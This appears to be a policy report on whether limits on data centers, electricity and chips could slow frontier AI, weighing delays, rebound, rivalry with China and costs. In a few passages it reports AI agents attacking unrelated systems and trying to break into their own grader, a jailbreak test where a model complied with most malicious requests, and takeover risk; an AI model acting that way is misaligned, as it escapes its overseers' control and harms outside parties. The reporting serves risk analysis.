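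The tariff hasn't kept large projects away either. By October 2026, AEP had contracts for 84 gigawatts of large loads across all its states, up 22%, mainly because of a single 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). That project is nearly twice the total capacity developers had signed for under the tariff by February.

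### Whether electricity is the binding constraint

A power shortage reduces compute only if there are more chips than the available electricity can run. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) concluded that this was true of the United States, while China was short of chips.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports that new sites in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, wait up to seven years for electricity. It also reports that hyperscalers can't power all the chips they already own, and Microsoft's chief executive said much the same in November 2025. In Santa Clara, California, two finished data centers designed for nearly 100 megawatts in total stood empty that month because the city's utility couldn't yet supply them.

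In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argued instead that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. OpenAI's data center capacity roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, which supports this view. But that doesn't show how fast the company would have grown with unlimited electricity, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. Technology executives also want faster permits, though, which gives them a reason to emphasize power shortages.

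Both views can be right, because a long wait in one place doesn't delay AI by the same amount. A developer facing a seven-year wait in Virginia can build in Texas or bring its own generators. In late 2026, memory supply limits the number of chips, while power mostly determines where they go and how soon after delivery they start working. Power could become the tighter limit once memory production catches up.

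### What doubling the price of electricity would do

An Nvidia rack of 72 chips costs about $3 million and draws 196 kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses a construction cost of $9 million per megawatt, which comes to about $1.76 million for the rack. The table shows the total cost, in thousands of dollars, if the rack runs at full power for five years and electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the American industrial average.

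| Cost over five years | At 9 cents | At 18 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Building | 1,764 | 1,764 |
| Electricity | 773 | 1,545 |
| Total | 5,537 | 6,309 |
| Electricity's share | 14% | 24% |

Doubling the price of electricity raises the total cost by 14%. If the building lasts for three generations of chips and only a third of its cost counts toward this rack, electricity makes up 18% of the total, so doubling its price raises the total by 18%. Including networking equipment, staff and interest would lower electricity's share.

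A developer with a fixed budget could then afford about 12% less compute, a loss equal to five weeks of growth at 4x a year. Electricity would have to cost about 73 cents per kilowatt-hour, eight times the original price, to halve the compute the same budget buys and cause a six-month delay.

Huang (2026) points out in *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom* that analysts' cost models often leave out generation and grid equipment. Including them doesn't change the result much. The 10-gigawatt site in Ohio needs $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, according to the Department of Energy, or about $82,000 for each 196-kilowatt rack. A new gas plant, at an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, would add $490,000 per rack. Together they are about a tenth of the rack's total cost, and the plant would replace some of the electricity the data center would otherwise buy.

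Waiting for electricity is more expensive for a data center than paying extra for it. If new chips deliver 30% more computing power per dollar each year, a $3 million rack that sits idle for a year loses about $690,000 in value, enough to pay for four and a half years of its electricity. A rule that raises the price of electricity but shortens the wait could therefore speed up AI development.

### Gas turbines, solar power and more efficient chips

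Data centers usually get around a slow grid connection by burning gas on site. When xAI opened its data center in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, either to open sooner or to improve reliability. A shortage of turbines now limits how many can install it quickly.

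Small turbines also emit more carbon dioxide than the average American grid, roughly half a tonne per megawatt-hour compared with under 0.4. Larger plants are more efficient, but the projects have become much larger too. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, plans 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation for its Ohio site, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). If efficient plants with that total capacity ran four fifths of the time, they would emit about 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around half a percent of US energy emissions.

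Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine shortage and most of the emissions, and Lovins considers solar one of the supplies that can grow fastest. But panels in a sunny area produce only about a quarter of their rated power on average, so a 1-gigawatt data center would need at least 4 gigawatts of panels, covering about 100 square kilometers. It would also need around 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through an ordinary night, and backup generators for cloudy weeks.

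A data center can also get connected sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. Epoch AI cites an estimate that existing American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centers cut back for about 22 hours a year. That is two and a half times the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. The data centers that cut back would lose about a quarter of a percent of their computing time.

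More efficient chips let developers do more computation with the same amount of power. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware does about 40% more computation per unit of electricity each year. Developers can also run chips below full power, which reduces electricity use by a larger percentage than it reduces speed. This is a good option when power is scarce and chips are plentiful, but a poor one during a chip shortage.

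### Training one model at 23 sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place could spread a training run across many sites. In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI described a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run split among 23 data centers next to existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The data centers would hold about 3.7 million chips and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest run at the time.

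Each site would keep a full copy of the model, process part of each batch of training text, and calculate how the model's parameters should change. The sites would then combine their results to update the model before starting the next batch. The run requires about 1.8 million of these updates, so each has to take less than about 4.8 seconds.

Exchanging the results takes about 0.22 seconds. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel around a 4,800-kilometer loop of fiber, and most of the rest is spent sending the data. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would last at most five days longer than at a single site.

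The network would cost about $410 million, including $290 million to install fiber and $120 million for switches. That adds less than 1% to the $90 billion cost of building the data centers, and the chips would cost another $150 billion.

Epoch AI doesn't expect these power plants to supply data centers. A distributed run would also have more points of failure and need permits in many states, and a future training method might require faster communication than the network allows. Companies would therefore prefer a single large campus when they can get one. But Google has already used the basic technique to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a similar method between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

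Training over the ordinary internet, with thousands of volunteers or small data centers, is much further from the frontier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest such runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models, and that this kind of training is unlikely to catch up this decade. So a government that limited large data centers wouldn't soon have to worry about frontier models trained on home computers.

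Spreading a training run over 23 sites gets around a limit on the size of each site or a shortage in one region, but not a limit on total electricity use, because the run doesn't need any less electricity.

### Which limits would slow AI

A tariff like Ohio's is unlikely to slow AI much. It makes speculative requests for power expensive, which shortens the queue for companies that are ready to build. Later protections for other customers have even less to do with the pace of AI. For example, in an August 2026 order, PUCO (2026) required data centers to give AEP Ohio 180 days' notice before returning to its default electricity supply.

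Ireland's current rule would mostly raise costs if a larger country adopted it, because developers could pay for the required power plants. It would also cause some delay while turbines and transformers are scarce. The effect on emissions would depend on whether the rule also required renewable power. Requiring only matching generation would encourage gas, but Ireland's renewable requirement offsets much of that.

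Refusing grid connections in one city or state delays particular projects, but it slows AI as a whole only if developers run out of alternatives. A long queue for connections would be a much stronger limit if governments also refused permits for on-site gas turbines. Developers would then have to wait, move, or build more solar power than most sites have room for.

A national cap on the electricity that AI data centers use, including what they generate themselves, would have the largest effect. Suppose such a cap froze the data centers' power at the current level everywhere frontier developers operate. If the developers could replace their chips fast enough to gain the full 40% a year from better efficiency, their compute would grow 1.4x a year instead of 4x. Each year of the freeze would delay AI by about nine months if compute alone drives progress. The delay would be about five months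 if algorithms keep improving without more compute, or about two and a half months if AI has also doubled the pace of progress.

These are upper estimates, because AI developers could still outbid other users for existing AI chips or move to countries without a cap. A cap on AI computing alone would also be hard to enforce, since a utility's meter records how much electricity a building uses but not what its computers are doing. A cap on all data centers would be easier to enforce, but AI companies could then buy capacity from ordinary cloud services and leave those services with the shortage.

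State commissions regulate most utilities' service to their customers, so a national cap would probably require an act of Congress. The Trump administration is instead helping data centers expand. For example, SB Energy's 10-gigawatt data center in Ohio will be on Department of Energy land.

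## What the proposals assume about delay, rivals and coordination

The table compares the main proposals and precedents. The delay estimates assume that compute would otherwise grow 4x a year. For the two national limits, the range depends on how much algorithms can improve without more compute.

| Case | Input affected | Likely effect on frontier AI | Time before it takes effect | Ease of evasion | Ease of reversal |
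|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup of Nvidia | Design and sale of chips | Up to about 10 weeks slower or faster, depending on how a court divides the company | Probably not before the 2030s | Moderate: buyers can switch to other chips | Very hard |
| Separation of Google and DeepMind | One developer's chips and money | Little, though DeepMind could fall six months behind | Years | Easy, if Google may rebuild its laboratory | Hard |
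| Federal data center bill, in force for 12 months | Sites for new chips | 2.5 to 10 months slower | Weeks | Hard in the United States, easier abroad | Easy, but stored chips could cause a jump |
| Permit pauses in New York and Singapore | Permits in one place | Almost none | One to two years | Easy: build next door | Easy |
| Grid limits in Dublin and central Ohio | New grid connections in one region | Almost none | Several years, because old contracts stay in force | Fairly easy | Easy |
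| National cap on data centers' electricity | Power for chips | 2.5 to 9 months slower for each year in force | Months | Hard, except by moving abroad | Easy |

These measures change who owns the chips, or where companies can install and power them, without limiting what developers may train. Only the two national limits would delay frontier AI by more than about ten weeks. Congress could also repeal either quickly, whereas a breakup takes years to arrange and is hard to undo.

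A breakup is a poor choice for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, gives forecasters' median dates for AI that fully automates software engineering, which range from 2027 to 2030. A court would probably split up Nvidia later than that, if at all.

Even a long delay makes AI safer only if researchers and governments use the time well, progress does not rebound afterward, and less careful rivals do not take the lead. The leading developers also have to cooperate, and whether they do depends partly on how many there are.

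### Whether the extra time would make AI safer

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants a slower pace because current models can act on their own and researchers can study directly how they go wrong. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

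There is little evidence that safety research is keeping pace. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

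AI's help with research may widen the gap between capabilities and safety, because much of safety research depends on judgment, and METR's tests showed that models do worse on tasks that require it. If people still have to do most safety research, they need time, which a slower pace would provide.

Estimates of how much the extra time would help are mostly guesses. In an example from the AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 1.5 years. The group assumes a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people if development proceeds at full speed. With strict limits on risk, the chance falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about both how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to make safe.

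A limit on data centers would also leave less compute for safety experiments and for monitoring deployed models, but a delay would give researchers more time to use the chips they have.

Which effect is larger depends on what drives progress. Suppose safety research always gets the same share of a developer's compute, and a dangerous capability is 12 months away. A law then halves the logarithmic growth rate of compute until the developer reaches that capability.

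| What drives algorithmic progress | Time until the capability | Computing done for safety by then |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 24 months | Twice as much as without the law |
| Labor alone | 16 months | About the same |
| Labor alone, after AI has doubled the pace | 14 months | About a fifth less |

In the last row, better algorithms limit the delay in reaching the capability to two months, but chips stay scarce throughout. Safety researchers gain those two months but can run fewer experiments. Work that needs few chips, such as reading models' outputs or drafting rules, still benefits from the full delay.

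A developer short of compute might also devote a smaller share of it to safety. The AI Futures Project would prevent this by regulating how developers use their chips. In one version, developers would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. They would also have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, but a company would have little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety research if it had to share the results with competitors.

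For a developer that now spends half its compute on improving capabilities, limiting that share to 5% would undo about 20 months of growth in that compute. This is a larger cut than a year-long construction halt would cause, and it wouldn't close or delay any data centers. But it would require auditors with extensive access to each company.

Governments have been slow to replace halts with new rules. AEP Ohio's halt lasted 28 months before a new tariff replaced it. Ireland took four years to move from case-by-case decisions to a general rule, and Singapore took about three to reopen applications. Those rules dealt with land and power lines, which officials understand much better than AI. If a law on dangerous models took as long to write, a five-month delay would cover only a small part of the time needed.

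Companies can act faster when they want to. Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and the evaluators had started work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### Whether progress would rebound after a halt

A halt on data center construction doesn't stop factories from making chips, so developers could build up a compute overhang and make up for much of the lost time afterward.

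In a hypothetical case, a developer has 100 units of compute and would normally have 400 after one year and 1,600 after two. A law prevents it from installing any chips during the first year. The table shows how its compute a year after the halt ends depends on the chip factories.

| During the 12-month halt | Compute when the halt ends | Compute a year later | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
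| (No halt) | 400 | 1,600 | – |
| Factories keep producing and the developer stores 300 units | 100 | 1,600 | None |
| Factories stop producing but keep expanding | 100 | 1,300 | About 2 months |
| Factories stop both producing and expanding | 100 | 400 | 12 months |

In the second row, the developer's compute grows 16x in the year after the halt, because it installs the 300 stored units as well as 1,200 new ones. This assumes the developer can finish enough buildings that year. If the buildings were ready when the halt ended, its compute could jump from 100 to 400 units almost at once.

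Algorithmic improvements also accumulate during the halt. If they total 3.5x, the first model trained with all 400 units could have 14x the effective compute of the last model before the halt, which is a normal year of progress. Some of that gain would appear during the halt, in models trained on the old chips, but the fourfold increase from new chips would come all at once. If algorithmic progress needs compute, researchers would have fewer new methods ready when the halt ended, though they could run the missed experiments quickly once the chips were available.

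A halt followed by a rebound leaves more time early in AI's development and less time later. Without a halt, the developer reaches 400 units after 12 months and 1,600 after another 12. With the halt and 16x growth afterward, it reaches 400 after 18 months and 1,600 only six months later. The AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable late in AI's development, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. In this example, the six months gained with today's models would be lost later, when models are more dangerous.

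That could still be a good trade if researchers learn as much from today's models as Amodei expects. A government could also limit how fast developers install stored chips after the halt, though the federal bill would leave that limit to later laws.

The overhang disappears only if chip production stops growing. The table's third row shows that idle factories aren't enough, because owners who keep adding machines can make up most of the lost output in a year. A lasting delay requires memory makers and TSMC to postpone new factories, which is more likely during a long halt than a short one. Limiting the production of high-bandwidth memory would avoid the problem, because it would prevent chips from being made and stored.

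An international agreement could create a much larger overhang, because it might last for years. The AI Futures Project calls the idle chips "dry tinder" and warns of very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Its plan for such an agreement therefore includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

### Whether China would overtake the United States

A delay that applied only to American developers would give Chinese ones time to catch up. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead, and the AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report puts the lead over Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, at four months. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat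 as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

Test scores are less consistent. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models scored 6% below American ones in June 2026, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily reported that the gap had shrunk to about 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

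At the end of that month the testing company Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. On the new version, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%. Qi Ruifeng, writing on the Chinese news site ifeng in December, noted that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. A percentage gap between scores therefore depends heavily on the test and can't be converted directly into months.

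Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States should widen its lead over China. If the government stopped chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centers and prevented distillation, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Anthropic expects a close race to make safety harder, because companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States had a large lead.

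In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that safety rules would barely affect the race. He estimates that the United States has 10 times as much compute as China, a lead of one to two years. The main American safety bills at the time would have required large developers to test their models and publish safety policies. People at AI companies told him this might add 1% to the cost of training, and he guesses that stricter audits would add another 1%. Together these would reduce the American advantage from 10x to about 9.8x, a loss of about five days if compute grows 4x a year.

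Alexander's argument supports testing and audits, but it doesn't apply to a one-sided halt. A 12-month freeze would cause a delay about 70 times as long as the rules he describes would. If China's compute kept growing 4x a year, the freeze would cut the American compute advantage from 10x to 2.5x. Alexander points out that most people who want a pause want China to join it. He also cites a projection in which selling advanced chips to China would reduce the American advantage to about 2x, so loosening export controls could shrink the lead as much as the freeze would.

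Comparing a 12-month delay with the current gap requires an assumption about how fast China would progress if the United States slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capabilities into those it develops with its own chips, talent and data, and those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. The American contribution would shrink if American developers slowed down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted entirely, although the current lead is four to eight months. That implies China would progress at a third to two thirds of its normal speed.

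The table starts from a seven-month American lead, the average for 2023 to 2025. In the right-hand column, China loses half a month of progress for every month the United States loses. The delays of 10, 5 and 2.5 months are the estimates for a year under the federal bill.

| Delay to American developers | Lead afterward if China keeps its normal speed | Lead afterward if China slows down too |
|---|---|---|
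| 12 months (complete stop) | China, by 5 months | United States, by 1 month |
| 10 months | China, by 3 months | United States, by 2 months |
| 5 months | United States, by 2 months | United States, by 4.5 months |
| 2.5 months | United States, by 4.5 months | United States, by about 6 months |

A one-year halt could therefore erase the United States' lead, but only if the halt worked well and China kept up its normal speed. If the United States had the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, it would at worst be level with China after a complete one-year stop. Someone who wants to slow American AI has a reason to support export controls, despite their mixed record so far.

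If China did overtake the United States, developers with weaker safety practices might lead the field. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, reports that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a separate US government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

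The United States could also end its halt early if China came close to catching up. Chips stored during the halt would help American developers pull ahead again, so this compute overhang makes a delay less risky as well as less durable. But ending the halt early would bring back the hurried race that the delay was supposed to prevent.

A slowdown might protect the American lead if developers used it to improve security. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models. If China steals each new model soon after it is built, faster progress in the United States adds little to the lead. But a data center halt wouldn't improve security by itself, and the federal bill doesn't require companies to improve it.

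### How many developers there should be

A slowdown is easier to arrange among a few developers than among many. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the top ten of Artificial Analysis's new index, which includes no Chinese models. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has dozens of strong developers. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to slow down, the chance of all of them agreeing would be 73% with three developers and only 8% with 24.

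Real companies don't decide independently, because each has more reason to slow down if its competitors do. When Amodei proposed a slower pace, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably within days. An agreement to slow down might break antitrust law, and any company could cheat on it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help create tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the tools would have to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

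Limits on data centers are easier to verify than rules about how companies use their chips. Satellites can photograph construction sites, so governments could check a construction halt without entering a building or reading a company's code. Rules on chip use need inspectors inside each developer, and more inspectors as the number of developers grows.

Having few developers also gives each of them more power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for slower development. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect the public but also help those companies keep their lead.

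*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares the dangers of concentrated and dispersed AI development. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt. They rate the risks of loss of human control over AI, misuse by criminals or terrorists, war between great powers, and lock-in, meaning a harmful political order that becomes permanent.

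| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| One US government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private developers with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Two researchers suggest that merging developers into one national project would reduce misuse but increase the risk of lock-in and war. They consider loss of control a high risk with either one developer or many, because developers would still be racing in both cases. On this view, the number of developers matters less than whether anyone can make all of them stop. These conclusions are the researchers' judgments and are not based on measurements.

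Breakups and data center halts would have opposite effects on the number of developers. Splitting DeepMind from Google could add a frontier developer, since Google might rebuild its own lab. A construction halt would favor companies that already have compute, since a new developer could get chips only by outbidding someone else. With fewer developers, a later agreement would be easier to reach, but power would be more concentrated, which many supporters of a halt oppose.

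Two governments could also bind all their developers, however many there were. The AI Futures Project expects an international agreement to gain years or even decades, compared with about a year for a slowdown in the United States alone. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss the idea at their AI talks in September 2026. Amodei notes that the White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could build some trust, but it wouldn't limit what either country develops. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

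### If adoption sets the pace

All of these arguments assume that the date AI reaches a given capability matters most. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the timing of AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a better way to test drugs.

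In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Both technologies changed society greatly, but only as people reorganized their work around them.

If adoption takes years, delaying frontier models by a few months does little to help society prepare, because companies will still be learning to use earlier models. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they criticize people who treat slower capability growth as the main defense against AI's dangers, and they would put more effort into making society resilient. Hospitals and power companies, for example, can strengthen their computer systems while AI development continues.

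Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If AI can't replace human researchers, algorithms will improve more slowly without new chips, and a data center halt will cause a longer delay. But explosive progress will also be less likely, so supporters of compute limits will have less reason to want the delay.

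Some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. A criminal group can use a new model for cyberattacks on the day it gets access, and OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems even though no hospital or bank had adopted them. AI developers also use their own models for research before anyone else can. The argument about slow adoption is therefore much stronger for jobs and medicine than for cyberattacks or loss of control, which are the main reasons people like Amodei want to slow AI down.

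## What a slowdown would cost and who would pay

Slowing AI would postpone investment and medical advances and make computing more expensive. It could also weaken the military position of a country that slowed down alone. The size of most of these losses depends on what AI would otherwise have achieved, which nobody can measure yet, but the money going into data centers is easier to count.

### Lost investment

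Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, but that total includes ordinary computing. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) attributes about 0.8% of GDP to AI, or roughly $250 billion a year, and about 1.5% to all computing infrastructure. The split is approximate because Epoch AI counts all computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend as AI.

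Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists estimated AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to economic growth in that quarter, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. The contribution would have been larger if the United States imported less of the equipment.

A halt would destroy only part of this value, because electricians and lenders would eventually find other projects and companies could build the same data centers later. The lasting loss is what the data centers would have earned in the meantime. If $250 billion of investment would have earned 10% a year, postponing it for a year would cost about $25 billion.

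A sudden halt could cost far more. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expects a construction ban to crash the AI market, which would also hurt shareholders and lenders. Towns would lose tax revenue and construction work. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cites an estimate that building data centers could create 4.7 million jobs in construction and skilled trades, though many of those workers would otherwise have jobs elsewhere.

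### Later cures and military risks

The think tank IFP lists faster economic growth and new cures among the benefits that a slowdown could postpone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, each month's delay in reaching that point would mean about 500,000 more deaths. But if clinical trials rather than discoveries were the bottleneck, each month's delay in AI might delay treatments by less than a month.

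A country that slowed down alone could also fall behind in military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and cyber defense. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country that pauses while its rival is six months behind, and finds that the rival overtakes it after about 12 months. The paper fitted its model to an assumption that the rival would need 12 months to catch up, so this result isn't independent evidence.

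Bostrom warns that exempting military projects from a halt would move AI work from civilian companies to the military, where there might be less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses.

### How scarcity enriches data center owners

A construction halt makes existing data centers more valuable. If customers spend a fixed total on compute and a halt leaves half as much compute as there would otherwise have been, the price doubles. If the price of an H100-equivalent rose from $2 to $4 an hour, a company renting out 100,000 of them would take in $3.5 billion a year instead of $1.75 billion, with no extra costs. A university with $1 million to spend would get 250,000 chip-hours instead of 500,000.

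Hyperscalers would collect most of the higher rents, since they own most of the world's AI compute. But they would lose the profits from data centers they had planned to build, so a halt might not make them richer overall. The clearest winners would be compute owners with no plans to expand. Koopman and Frazier add that a halt would give the officials who control permits the power to decide who gets to compute.

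Small companies and universities that rent chips by the hour would pay higher prices immediately, while long contracts would protect OpenAI and Anthropic for a while. Masley, a blogger who writes about data centers and worries about AI risk, thinks limits on construction mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, while developers keep training new models. The public would then have less experience of what AI can do, even as it kept improving.

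The main drawbacks of a breakup would be years of litigation and the disruption of work that one company now coordinates. But splitting Nvidia into competing companies could make chips cheaper, and innovation in the affected fields rose after the breakup of AT&T.

### Electricity bills and pollution

Supporters of data center halts expect lower electricity bills and cleaner air in return. The evidence on bills is mixed. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and a recent auction raised those payments by $6.3 billion. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy E3 that attributed about half of an earlier increase to growing peak demand, mostly from data centers. If the same share applied to the $6.3 billion, data centers would have cost each of the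 region's 67 million people nearly $50. A halt would prevent further increases, but existing data centers would keep using power.

Where the grid has spare capacity, data centers can lower bills by sharing its fixed costs. Depp, who opposes moratoriums, cites research that found slightly lower prices between 2015 and 2024 where electricity sales had grown more. Georgia's regulators expect a typical household to save about $50 a year under a plan that relies partly on revenue from large new customers. E3 found no evidence that other customers had systematically subsidized data centers, but an industry group paid for its report.

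Governments can protect households from higher electricity bills without stopping data center construction. Utilities had created at least 38 special tariffs for large customers by early 2026, according to E3, and many require data centers to pay for the equipment they need.

Reducing pollution could bring substantial benefits if nobody built the data centers elsewhere. The gas plants planned for SB Energy's Ohio site would emit about 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At an assumed climate cost of $200 per tonne, avoiding those emissions would be worth nearly $5 billion a year. If the project moved to another state, Ohio residents would breathe cleaner air, but the climate wouldn't benefit.

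Saving water is a weaker reason for a national halt. American data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, a small share of the country's water use. However, a single site can strain supplies in a dry area.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Let p be the chance of losing everything AI could bring, for example through human extinction, and let p′ be the lower chance after a year's delay. If the delay forfeits a share c of the value at stake, it is worthwhile when

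(1 − p′)(1 − c) > 1 − p

This rearranges to

p − p′ > c(1 − p′)

If a delay would reduce the value of AI's benefits by a small fraction c, it has to reduce the risk of losing those benefits by enough to make up for that. When the risk is small, the delay has to reduce it by about c. When the remaining risk is 50%, reducing it by about c/2 is enough, because there is only a 50% chance of receiving the benefits that the delay would diminish.

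Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 19%, and successful AI would let people alive now live for many centuries. If only those people count, the main loss from waiting is that some of them die before AI arrives. About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population each year. The chance of success without the delay is 80%, so the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.6 percentage points (0.75% of 80%) to make up for those deaths. It cuts the risk by 1 point, so it is worthwhile on these assumptions.

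If future generations count too, and civilization could last 10 million years, a year's delay forfeits only a ten-millionth of that time, so almost any reduction in extinction risk would justify it. The answer is different when only people alive today count. They would also lose everything to extinction, but those who die during the delay lose everything AI could have given them, while a civilization that starts a year later loses very little.

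Other dangers can make waiting worse for future generations. If nuclear war or a pandemic has a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, and advanced AI would remove that danger, then c is about 0.1%.

| Who counts | Share of value lost in a year (c) | Reduction in risk needed, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 0.75% | 0.6 percentage points |
| Future generations too, with no other dangers | 0.00001% | 0.00001 points |
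| Future generations too, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers | 0.1% | 0.08 points |

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) uses similar reasoning and finds that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent. For example, if other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year and safety work removes a twentieth of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the AI risk falls to about 2%.

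### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

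The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. The left side is about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, so the left side rises until it reaches 10.

How fast the left side rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before the left side reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling, and society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is 5, and society should stop immediately for either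 value of γ.

In his second model, Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk and allows for AI lengthening lives. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting under these assumptions.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI also doubles life expectancy to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Longer lives would raise it much more. The AI Futures Project's example of a 75% risk at full speed is higher than any figure in the table.

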